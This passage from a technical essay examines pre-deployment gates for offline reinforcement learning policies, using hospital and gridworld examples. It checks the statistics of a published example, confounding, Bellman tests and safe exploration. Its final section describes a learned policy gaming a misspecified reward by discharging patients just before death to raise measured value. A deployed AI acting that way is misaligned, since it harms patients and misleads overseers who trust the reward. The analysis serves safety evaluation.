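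A separate test on recent returns would detect the change within about 200 patients instead of 17,000. At release, the hospital had a lower bound of 0.685 on the policy's value. It can review each batch of 200 patients and raise an alarm if an upper bound on the batch's average return falls below 0.685. Sharing δ over the reviews with the schedule above keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, as long as the policy's true value stays at or above 0.685. Even at the twelfth review, an observed rate of 0.50 would give an upper bound of 0.64 and trigger the alarm.

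This test detects a fall in the policy's own results but not its cause. If sicker patients start to arrive, success rates may fall even though the policy is still the best available. The test also can't detect an improvement in the other treatment. If that treatment's success rate rose from 0.60 to 0.90, the deployed policy's returns would stay at 0.70, which is 0.20 below what the other treatment would achieve.

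To detect either kind of change, the hospital would have to keep giving the other treatment to some patients chosen at random. If it did this for 5% of patients, each batch of 200 would include ten. A single test would need about 37 such patients, or nearly four batches, to show that a treatment with a success rate of 0.90 had overtaken one at 0.70.

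## The published gridworld example, checked step by step

Steier illustrates the two gates with a 10 × 10 grid and episodes of 30 steps. A pessimistic learner trains a candidate policy on 5,000 episodes logged from a policy that moves at random. The candidate fails the coverage gate. The operator then collects 200 more episodes by running the candidate with occasional random moves, after which it passes. The suboptimality certificate is below the tolerance, so the operator deploys the policy.

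| Measurement | Needed to pass | 5,000 random episodes | With 200 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effective sample size (ESS) | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of the weights | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of the leverage scores | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Certificate, as a share of the largest return | at most 0.15 | not computed | 0.12 |

The example shows the order of the steps clearly, but several of the numbers don't fit together.

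### The weights average too much

True importance weights average 1 over the data. If their 99th percentile were 115, at least 1% of the rows would have a weight of 115 or more, and those rows alone would bring the average to at least 1.15. So, apart from sampling error, the 99th percentile of true weights can't exceed 100.

The ESS widens the gap. It is at least 74 at every step, including the step where the percentile is 115. Fifty rows with a weight of 115 and 4,950 rows with a weight of 0 would give an ESS of only 50. Reaching 74 with the least added weight means giving each of the other 4,950 rows a weight of about 0.25, which raises the average to 1.40. Clipping can't explain an average this high, because it only lowers weights.

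An average of 1.40 is about 2.5 standard errors above 1. With 30 steps to pick from, this could be due to chance. More likely, a classifier estimated the weights, and estimated weights need not average 1. But an average that far off would mean that the classifier was poorly calibrated, and the operator should fix it before drawing any conclusion about coverage. In a grid this small, a classifier with one feature for each state-action pair could reproduce the ratios of the counts, which average at most 1 over the rows used to fit them.

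The ESS of 74 is also surprisingly high for the simplest version of the grid. Suppose there are four possible moves, every move succeeds, all episodes start in the same cell, and the candidate takes a shortest route to a distant goal. After three moves, at most 3 in 64 random episodes are in the same cell as the candidate, and a quarter of those make the same next move. That is about 59 of the 5,000 episodes, so the ESS is already below 74. After nine moves, it is below 1. The example must therefore have moves that sometimes fail, varied starting cells or a nearby goal, and Steier doesn't describe any of these.

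The figures after the extra collection, 312 and 21, are consistent with each other. Steier is also right that more random episodes would have been a poor substitute. Another 5,000 would have raised the ESS to only about 148 and left the 99th percentile roughly the same, because more data from the same policy don't change the ratios.

### Too many pairs seen only once

The learner uses one feature for each state-action pair, so a row's leverage is again 1/(n + λ), where n counts the records of its pair at that step. With two or more records, the leverage is at most 0.5, so a row can score 0.81 only if its pair appears exactly once. If the 95th percentile is 0.81, at least 5% of the 5,000 rows have scores that high, so at least 250 pairs have a single record.

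A grid with four moves has 400 state-action pairs. The probability that a pair appears exactly once is highest, at about 37%, when its expected count is 1. The expected number of pairs that appear exactly once is therefore at most about 147, however the random policy distributes its visits. A count of 250 would be about ten standard deviations higher. If the visits were spread evenly, each pair would have 12 or 13 records and a leverage of about 0.08.

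Steier doesn't give the number of moves. With eight directions there would be 800 pairs, and the limit would rise to about 294. Even then, reaching 250 would require the random policy to spend most of its time in a few cells and try almost all the remaining pairs about once each.

The regularisation constant λ isn't given either, but no single value fits both leverage figures. A score of 0.81 needs one record and λ ≈ 0.23, while 0.42 needs two records and λ ≈ 0.38. (Averaging the percentiles over the 30 steps could explain the 0.42, but some step would still need 250 single records to produce the 0.81.)

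### A certificate from 5,200 episodes

The survey gives SAH³/ε² as the worst-case number of episodes needed to learn a policy within ε of the best, up to constants and logarithms. Here S = 100, A = 4 and H = 30. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the largest return is 30, so a certificate of 0.12 corresponds to ε = 3.6. The formula gives

100 × 4 × 30³ / 3.6² ≈ 833,000 episodes,

or 160 times as many as the example has. With 5,200 episodes, it gives an ε of about 46, which is more than the largest possible return.

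*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm can achieve this rate at every level of accuracy, and that the rate matches the known lower bound. Earlier algorithms reached the best rate only after a very large number of initial episodes. The result applies to a program that chooses where to explore, so relying mostly on random moves can't improve the worst case.

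The dynamics of an ordinary grid don't change from step to step, so the lower minimum applies. It is of order SAH²/ε², or about 27,800 episodes, which is still more than five times the number in the example. The second term in Dann and colleagues' guarantee for ORLC is 300 million episodes here.

We can also apply the published formula directly to data of this size. If the 5,200 episodes are spread evenly, each pair has 390 records over all steps. With δ = 0.05, one term of the error margin is then about 106,000, so the certificate is at its maximum of 1.0. That term is known to be loose, but even if we drop it and assume that every move succeeds, the allowance for error in the estimated rewards is still 0.16 per step. Over the episode, this adds up to at least 0.16 of the largest return, which alone exceeds both the reported certificate and the tolerance.

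Environments with little randomness can need far less data. Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees, and they prove a stronger bound for these environments. When there is almost no randomness, the requirement falls to order SAH²/ε, or 100,000 episodes here. If the operator also knows that moves and rewards are deterministic and don't depend on the step, one record of each of the 400 state-action pairs is enough to determine the whole grid, and the certificate could be 0.

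A certificate of 0.12 is therefore possible under some assumptions, but Steier doesn't state them or give δ, the formula or code for rerunning the example. The figures illustrate the workflow but are not evidence that it works.

### The gate ran after the learning

Although Steier wants the coverage check to come first, the gate in this example ran after the learner had produced the candidate. The refusal therefore saved no computation, but it blocked deployment, which matters more.

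The refusal also applied only to the candidate policy. A mixture of the candidate and the random policy might have passed, and would have been worth testing before collecting new data.

Steier also doesn't say whether the learner ran again on the enlarged dataset. If it did, the new episodes followed the old candidate, and the second coverage check should have used the new candidate. If it didn't, the policy that passed is the same one that had failed, and the only change is that the operator has run a version of it 200 times.

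### Collecting data with a refused policy

Running a policy and adding the episodes to the dataset will almost certainly get it through the weight tests. The 200 new episodes make up 1/26 of the enlarged dataset. If they had followed the candidate exactly, every state and action it visits would appear in the pooled data at least 1/26 as often as under the candidate. No true weight could then exceed 26, and the ESS would be about 200 or more. Steier's tests allow a maximum weight of 30 and require an ESS of 200, so the candidate would pass both however badly it behaved.

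The random moves weaken these limits. If one move in ten is random, fewer than half of the new episodes are still on the candidate's exact route after ten moves. But the same reasoning still applies, and the reported 21 and 312 are close to what the extra episodes alone would produce.

The second pass is correct, because the data cover the candidate by then, but it comes too late to protect anyone during those 200 episodes. The delay is harmless in a simulated grid, but suppose a hospital used a refused policy that raised mortality from 6% to 16%. Treating 200 patients with it would cause about 20 extra deaths before the gate ran again.

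The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating this stage as an extension of offline learning. Once a policy starts collecting data, it controls a live system and has to meet the safety requirements for one. Neither of Steier's gates covers this stage. The policy had failed the coverage gate and had not yet been tested at the certificate gate.

### A safer way to collect the data

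One approach limits total losses relative to the current policy, or baseline. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes algorithms that may explore only while their performance so far stays close to what the baseline would have achieved. Suppose the total return must never fall below 90% of the baseline's. After 1,800 episodes with the baseline, the operator can run 200 episodes that earn nothing and still meet this limit.

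That calculation also shows the weakness of a cumulative limit, since all 200 bad episodes could come in a row. When decisions follow one another, exploration can also lead to a state from which even the baseline can't recover, so switching back halfway through an episode may not help.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a floor on the expected return of every episode. Its algorithm, StepMix, blends the baseline's action probabilities with those of an exploratory policy. It uses lower confidence bounds to keep each episode's expected return above the floor, with high probability, throughout learning. This constraint slows learning. One term in the bound on total losses is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the expected loss the operator will accept per episode, so halving κ quadruples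 that term.

Under such a floor, the candidate may have to start with very few decisions. Suppose nothing is known about it, and the operator will accept an expected loss of at most 5% of the largest return in a 30-step episode. To be safe in the worst case, the candidate can make only about one decision in 600. Its share can grow as the data rule out the worst outcomes. Logged data help from the start, and Li and colleagues extend their guarantee to cases where the baseline has to be learned from a log, provided that the log is large enough and came from a safe policy. The gridworld's random policy would be a strange baseline, but in a hospital the doctors' own decisions could serve as one.

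*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) addresses nearly the same situation as the example, where a policy learned offline has never run and the operator wants to estimate its value without losing much in the process. The method keeps a running safety budget, collecting informative data while the budget is positive and returning to the baseline when it runs out.

Running the candidate doesn't always produce the most informative data. Suppose the candidate chooses two treatments equally often, but the results of one have three times the standard deviation of the other. For a single decision, the best plan is to give the more variable treatment 75% of the time. If the candidate always picks the same action in a given state, however, this rule amounts to running the candidate. Steier's choice of data was therefore reasonable for estimating such a policy's value, but it set no limit on the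 losses.

SaVeR's analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards and safety costs are unknown. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in some environments no safe method can collect the data efficiently, even if the amount of noise in the rewards is known. An operator in such an environment may have to keep the current policy.

Random moves are a crude way to explore. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) study online platforms that add random exploration to their current policy. They find this safe but not the most informative option, and design a logging policy that gathers more informative data while still performing competitively. The gridworld example lacks even that safety because it adds random moves to the refused candidate, not the current policy. If the operator can list the dangerous states, a shield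 like the one Galesloot and colleagues build from logged data could at least block the riskiest moves.

For a hospital, a safer version of the 200 episodes would start from the doctors' current practice. The candidate policy would make a small, randomly chosen share of the decisions, choosing only treatments that doctors already use for similar patients, and doctors could override it. The hospital would set a minimum policy value and a maximum number of patients beforehand, and raise the candidate's share only while a lower bound on the blended policy's value stayed above that minimum.

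The data to collect also depend on the gate. Episodes along the candidate's route help it pass the coverage gate, but a small suboptimality certificate also requires records of actions that might do better than the candidate's. The 200 episodes in the example contain few of these, apart from occasional random moves.

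## What each gate catches and what passes both

Steier calls the two gates, used in sequence, "layered protection" against overfitting and overconfident improvement from narrow data. A learned policy can fail in other ways. The table is for an operator who has fixed the coverage gate's blind spots and uses a certificate whose margins allow for the search over policies.

| Failure | Coverage gate | Certificate gate |
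|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | Refuses | Refuses |
| Optimiser error | Passes | Refuses |
| Overfitting | Refuses only where data are thin | Refuses if the shortfall exceeds the tolerance |
| Wrong function class | Passes | Passes if the certificate relies on the same class |
| Hidden confounding | Passes | Passes |
| Changed environment | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong reward | Passes | Passes |

Both gates refuse when the data are narrow. In the earlier example, four patients received a deadly treatment and all happened to survive. A policy that gives everyone this treatment has an effective sample size (ESS) of at most 4. The lower bound on its value is −83, so its certificate is 183 on a scale of 200 points.

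An optimiser can also return a poor policy from good data, perhaps because it has a bug or was stopped too early. Suppose doctors give half the patients in a common state a treatment that raises survival from 0.80 to 0.90, but the candidate policy never gives it. Half of these patients' records match the candidate, so coverage is excellent. But except with probability δ, the certificate is at least the true shortfall of 0.10, so an operator with a tolerance of 0.05 refuses the policy.

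Overfitting can also happen with ample data. The 20 equally good candidates in the earlier search example had 1,000 returns each, five times Steier's minimum ESS, and the winner still looked better than it was. If a search picks a policy that is much worse than the best one, a certificate that accounts for the search will show the gap.

Both gates use only the log, so neither can detect a later change in the environment. The hospital has to detect it by monitoring results after release. A change in the mix of patients would be easier to spot by comparing new patients with the logged ones. Steier's coverage gate doesn't do this, because it simulates the candidate policy in a model fitted to the log.

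No row shows the coverage gate refusing a policy that a valid certificate would pass. The gate adds protection when the certificate is invalid. Suppose doctors gave doses of 10 and 20 mg and the candidate policy gives 40 mg. A certificate based on a linear effect of dose extrapolates from the lower doses and can be small, but a coverage check on the actual doses finds no records at 40 mg.

### When two gates are little better than one

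Suppose each gate passes 10% of bad policies. If the gates' errors are independent, 1% of bad policies pass both. If both gates pass the same bad policies, 10% pass both, and the second gate catches none that the first missed.

Adding a second gate helps much less when some of the two gates' errors have the same cause. Suppose 8% of bad policies come from confounded records and both gates pass all of them. If each gate also passes about 2.2% of the other bad policies, it passes 10% of bad policies in total. Even if those remaining errors are independent, about 8% of bad policies pass both gates.

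Both gates use the same dataset, so an error in it can affect both. Suppose a hospital merges two exports of its records and every stay appears twice. The ESS doubles, say from 120 to 240, and a policy that should fail the coverage gate passes. The certificate's margins shrink by a factor of √2, which lowers a certificate of 0.17 to 0.12, so the policy also passes the second gate if the tolerance is 0.15.

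The two gates may also share a learned model, whose wrong predictions can make a rare drug look both well covered and valuable. A certificate based on counts has margins for this kind of error, but one based on a neural network usually has no such guarantee. Shared features cause a similar problem. If they leave out kidney function, neither the leverage scores nor the margins of a linear certificate distinguish patients with healthy kidneys from those with failing ones.

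Using separate data for each stage makes some errors independent. In *Certified Safety Curation*, a program learns to score episodes for safety from comparisons between short clips. The method then uses a separate sample of 200 labelled episodes to test whether at most 25% of the highest-scoring episodes are unsafe. When the researchers flipped up to 30% of the comparisons, the scores got worse, but the rate of false certificates stayed within the allowed 10% because the labels were still correct. A second sample from the same hospital would not protect against confounding in this way, because the same doctors would have made the decisions in both samples.

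Adding a second gate also increases the number of good policies refused. If the coverage gate refuses 20% of good policies and the certificate gate refuses 30%, together they refuse 44% if their errors are independent, and between 30% and 50% otherwise. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use both gates, and 900 of them have bad candidates. With independent errors, 9 bad policies and 56 good ones reach patients, so 14% of the deployed policies are bad. With the shared cause described above, 72 bad policies get through, and 56% of the deployed policies are bad.

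Actual refusal rates can be much higher. The policies in *Certified Safety Curation* met their safety budgets on 12 of 15 simulated robot tasks, but the procedure certified only four of them. As a gate, it would have refused the other eight safe policies as well as the three unsafe ones. Certificates can also be unreliable when they are rare. On one navigation task, about 5% of the calibration samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. The guarantee allows this because it limits how often false certificates occur across all uses of the procedure, including those that issue no certificate.

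### Testing the function class

Neither gate checks whether the function class suits the problem. Steier proposes a separate check for this, the Bellman residual test, to run before the coverage gate. The operator must:

1. Collect episodes under a random or varied policy, and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Work backwards from the last step, fitting a function fₕ(s, a) by regression to the target y = r + max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′).
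3. Compute the residual, fₕ(s, a) − y, for each held-out record.
4. Average the squared residuals at each step, and pass the class if the average is at most ε² at every step.

Steier interprets large residuals at every step as a failure of realizability, and residuals that are large at early steps but small at late ones as a failure of Bellman completeness.

The flaw is that the target depends on a single, random next state. For a given state and action,

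E[(f − y)²] = (f − E[y])² + Var(y).

Only the first term measures the error in f. The second is randomness in the rewards and next states, and it remains no matter how much data the operator collects.

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives no reward and leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The second gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The true value at the first step is 0.5, but the target in each record is either 0 or 1, so every residual is 0.5 in size and the average squared residual is 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.01, so the true value function fails.

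Suppose a class can't distinguish the good state from the bad one and assigns both a value of 0.5. Its average squared residual is 0 at the first step, where every target is now 0.5, and 0.25 at the second. The correct class has an average squared residual of 0.25 at the first step and 0 at the second. Both classes fail, and the correct one shows the pattern that Steier attributes to a lack of completeness. An operator who followed this advice would start changing a class that was already correct.

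The noise is far larger on the hospital's scale. For a patient with a 6% risk of death, the return has a variance of about 2,256, while a tolerance of ε = 2 sets the limit at 4.

One of several known repairs is *double sampling*, which uses two independent next states for the same state and action. The operator multiplies the two residuals instead of squaring one, so the noise averages out. In the example, the product is 0.25 when the two next states match and −0.25 when they differ, for an average of 0. A simulator can supply the second next state. A log can do so only if the same state and action occur more than once, which is common with 60 states but rare with raw measurements.

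Another repair estimates the noise and subtracts it. The operator fits a second, more flexible model to the same targets and compares the two models' errors on held-out data. If the flexible model predicts the correct average of 0.5, its squared error is 0.25. The true value function has the same error, so the difference is 0. A function that predicted 0.7 would have an error of 0.29, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of its 0.2 mistake. But if the second model makes the same mistake as the first, the difference is again close to 0 and the bad class passes.

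The operator can also average the residuals within groups of similar patients before squaring them. Residuals of 0.5 and −0.5 then cancel, while the function that predicts 0.7 has an average residual of 0.2. Many small groups work best, because the function's overestimates and underestimates also cancel when they fall in the same group.

Even a repaired test needs a stricter threshold than ε². Suppose the squared error in f, excluding noise, averages ε² at each step, and the data cover both the candidate and the best policy with a coefficient of at most C. The standard bound on the shortfall of a policy that follows f is then 2H√C·ε, or about 63ε with H = 10 steps and C = 10. The test also checks only the functions it happens to fit, but Bellman completeness must hold for every function in the class.

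The first step is a problem for a hospital, which can't treat patients at random to test a function class. It can run the test on its existing records instead, but those records provide little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely chose.

### Treatments chosen for unrecorded reasons

Hidden confounding can produce excellent results at both gates. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state are frail, and doctors notice this but don't write it down. The doctors give a drug to 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones, and the drug lowers survival by five percentage points in both groups.

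| Patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Frail | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both groups, as they appear in the records | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Treated patients do better in the records because four out of five of them are robust. A policy that treats everyone therefore looks seven points better than one that treats nobody, but it is five points worse.

Half the patients received the drug, so the ESS for this policy is half the sample. With 50,000 records of each choice and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 0.013, although the true shortfall is 0.05. More records would bring the certificate closer to 0.

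Steier recommends *sensitivity analysis*, in which the operator assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors affect treatment and computes the range of possible values. If those factors can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Γ, the value of treating everyone in this example could be as low as 1 − 0.07(1 + Γ), and the value of treating nobody as high as 1 − 0.105(1 + 1/Γ). These bounds are equal at Γ = 1.5, so a fairly modest hidden influence could account for the whole apparent benefit.

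Frailty in fact changes the odds by a factor of 4. A certificate that allowed for this would be about 0.22, which is valid but much too large for a tolerance of 0.05. The operator has to choose Γ from medical knowledge, because it can't be estimated from the records.

Medical statisticians often check a related condition, *covariate balance*. They model how doctors chose treatments and weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If the model is right, the weighted treatment groups should be alike in age, blood pressure and everything else in the model.

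Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to a sepsis dataset used in many studies of learned treatment policies. The records cover up to 18 four-hour steps. At each step, doctors chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Spear and colleagues trained several models to predict these choices, kept the best one, and compared patients who received different sequences of treatments.

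The weighted records didn't meet the usual standard for balance, a standardised difference below 0.25. Weighting improved balance only for the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data. When the researchers considered only the five levels of fluids, it improved balance for the first four steps in the test data.

Spear and colleagues leave open whether the studies are biased or the check stops working over many steps. Their results suggest the second explanation. Two steps with 25 actions allow 625 treatment sequences, and so do four steps with five actions. Weighting therefore stopped helping at the same number of sequences in both cases, as we would expect if too few patients shared each sequence. When Spear and colleagues cut the training data to the size of the test set, the number of improved steps also fell to the test set's level.

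Failing the 0.25 threshold is weak evidence of bias for another reason. Spear and colleagues divide the difference between groups by its standard error, which is much smaller than the usual standard deviation. They acknowledge that this gives larger values and that the old threshold may not apply. Even if the groups were balanced, chance would produce an average absolute value of about 0.8 in large samples.

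Clipping or rescaling the weights made weighting misleadingly appear to help at every step. Over many steps, the probability of a patient's exact sequence of treatments becomes so small that every weight is clipped to the same ceiling, which makes the weighted comparison identical to the unweighted one. Rescaling has a similar effect when only one patient received a given sequence, because that patient's weight becomes 1 regardless of the original probability.

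Even a convincing pass would not rule out hidden confounding. In the example with frail patients, everyone is in the same recorded state, so the treated and untreated groups match on every recorded variable. Yet 80% of the treated patients are robust, compared with 20% of the untreated. Spear and colleagues call balance necessary but not sufficient for a valid conclusion. They also argue that the check can expose a missing variable, but their derivation compares the groups on that variable too, which is impossible if nobody recorded it.

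Balance is easier to achieve with only one decision. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) applies the check to the choice of which advertisement to show. After weighting, every recorded variable met a threshold of 0.20. The sepsis result is therefore a reason for caution about weighting over long sequences of treatments, not about weighting in general.

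### Whether checks before training predict the result

*Certified Safety Curation* also measures how well the make-up of a training set predicts the finished policy's behaviour. The researchers trained five policies on each of the 15 tasks and ran each of the 75 policies for 2,000 episodes. They compared each policy's average safety cost with three statistics of its training set, after removing differences between tasks.

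| Training-set statistic | Rank correlation with the policy's cost |
|---|---|
| Number of episodes selected | 0.32 |
| Share of the original data kept | 0.36 |
| Share of unsafe episodes | 0.30 |

These correlations are statistically significant, but each statistic accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The two over-budget training runs mentioned earlier had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6 against a budget of 25. The other three runs of the same procedure on that task had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, and the training-set statistics did little to predict the difference.

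In a second comparison in the same paper, covering 235 pairs of training sets and policies, the share of unsafe episodes explained 41% of the variation in cost within tasks. But these pairs included training sets that the researchers had selected at random or by return, and many of those were badly contaminated. A check on the data can separate clean training sets from contaminated ones, but it is much less useful for comparing sets that the same procedure has already cleaned, which are the kind a gate must finally decide on.

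Clean data can still produce an unsafe policy. Policies trained only on episodes within the safety budget went over budget on 3 of 20 tasks. Data with many unsafe episodes can also produce a safe policy. On the CarRun task, more than half the logged episodes were over budget, but a policy that copied all the episodes had an average cost of 0.7 against a budget of 10.

A threshold that is safe for one learning method can also be too loose for another. The researchers trained two methods on the same certified training sets: one that simply copies the data, and the constrained decision transformer, a neural network designed to achieve a requested return and safety cost. With a limit of 25% unsafe episodes, the transformer stayed within budget in all 36 runs. With a limit of 40%, it stayed within budget on only 14 of 24 training sets, compared with 22 for copying. Copying averages over the unsafe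 episodes, whereas the transformer favours high returns, which in these data often come from unsafe episodes.

Running the finished policies gave better evidence, and 2,000 episodes per policy were enough to certify that the average cost was within budget for all five policies on 10 of the 15 tasks. An ESS computed for the final candidate should also predict more than these training-set statistics, because it accounts for the policy's own choices, but Steier reports no test of this.

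### When the logged reward is wrong

Neither gate checks whether the logged reward is the right measure of success. The diuretic policy earns 100 points for every patient who leaves the hospital alive, including one who dies at home the next day. If a policy discharges two patients in every hundred just before they would have died in hospital, its value rises by four points although nobody lives longer. With good coverage and enough data, its certificate can still be close to 0. A better optimiser would find more of these discharges. Companies that release language models rely more on tests of behaviour and on human review. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* made release depend on capability thresholds and safeguards, and an internal advisory group made recommendations that company leaders could accept or reject. OpenAI has since overhauled these controls, and its new requirements for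 developing models vary with the level of risk (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, August 2026). Testers and reviewers can object to behaviour that earns a high reward, which neither gate can do, but their approval has no stated failure probability δ.
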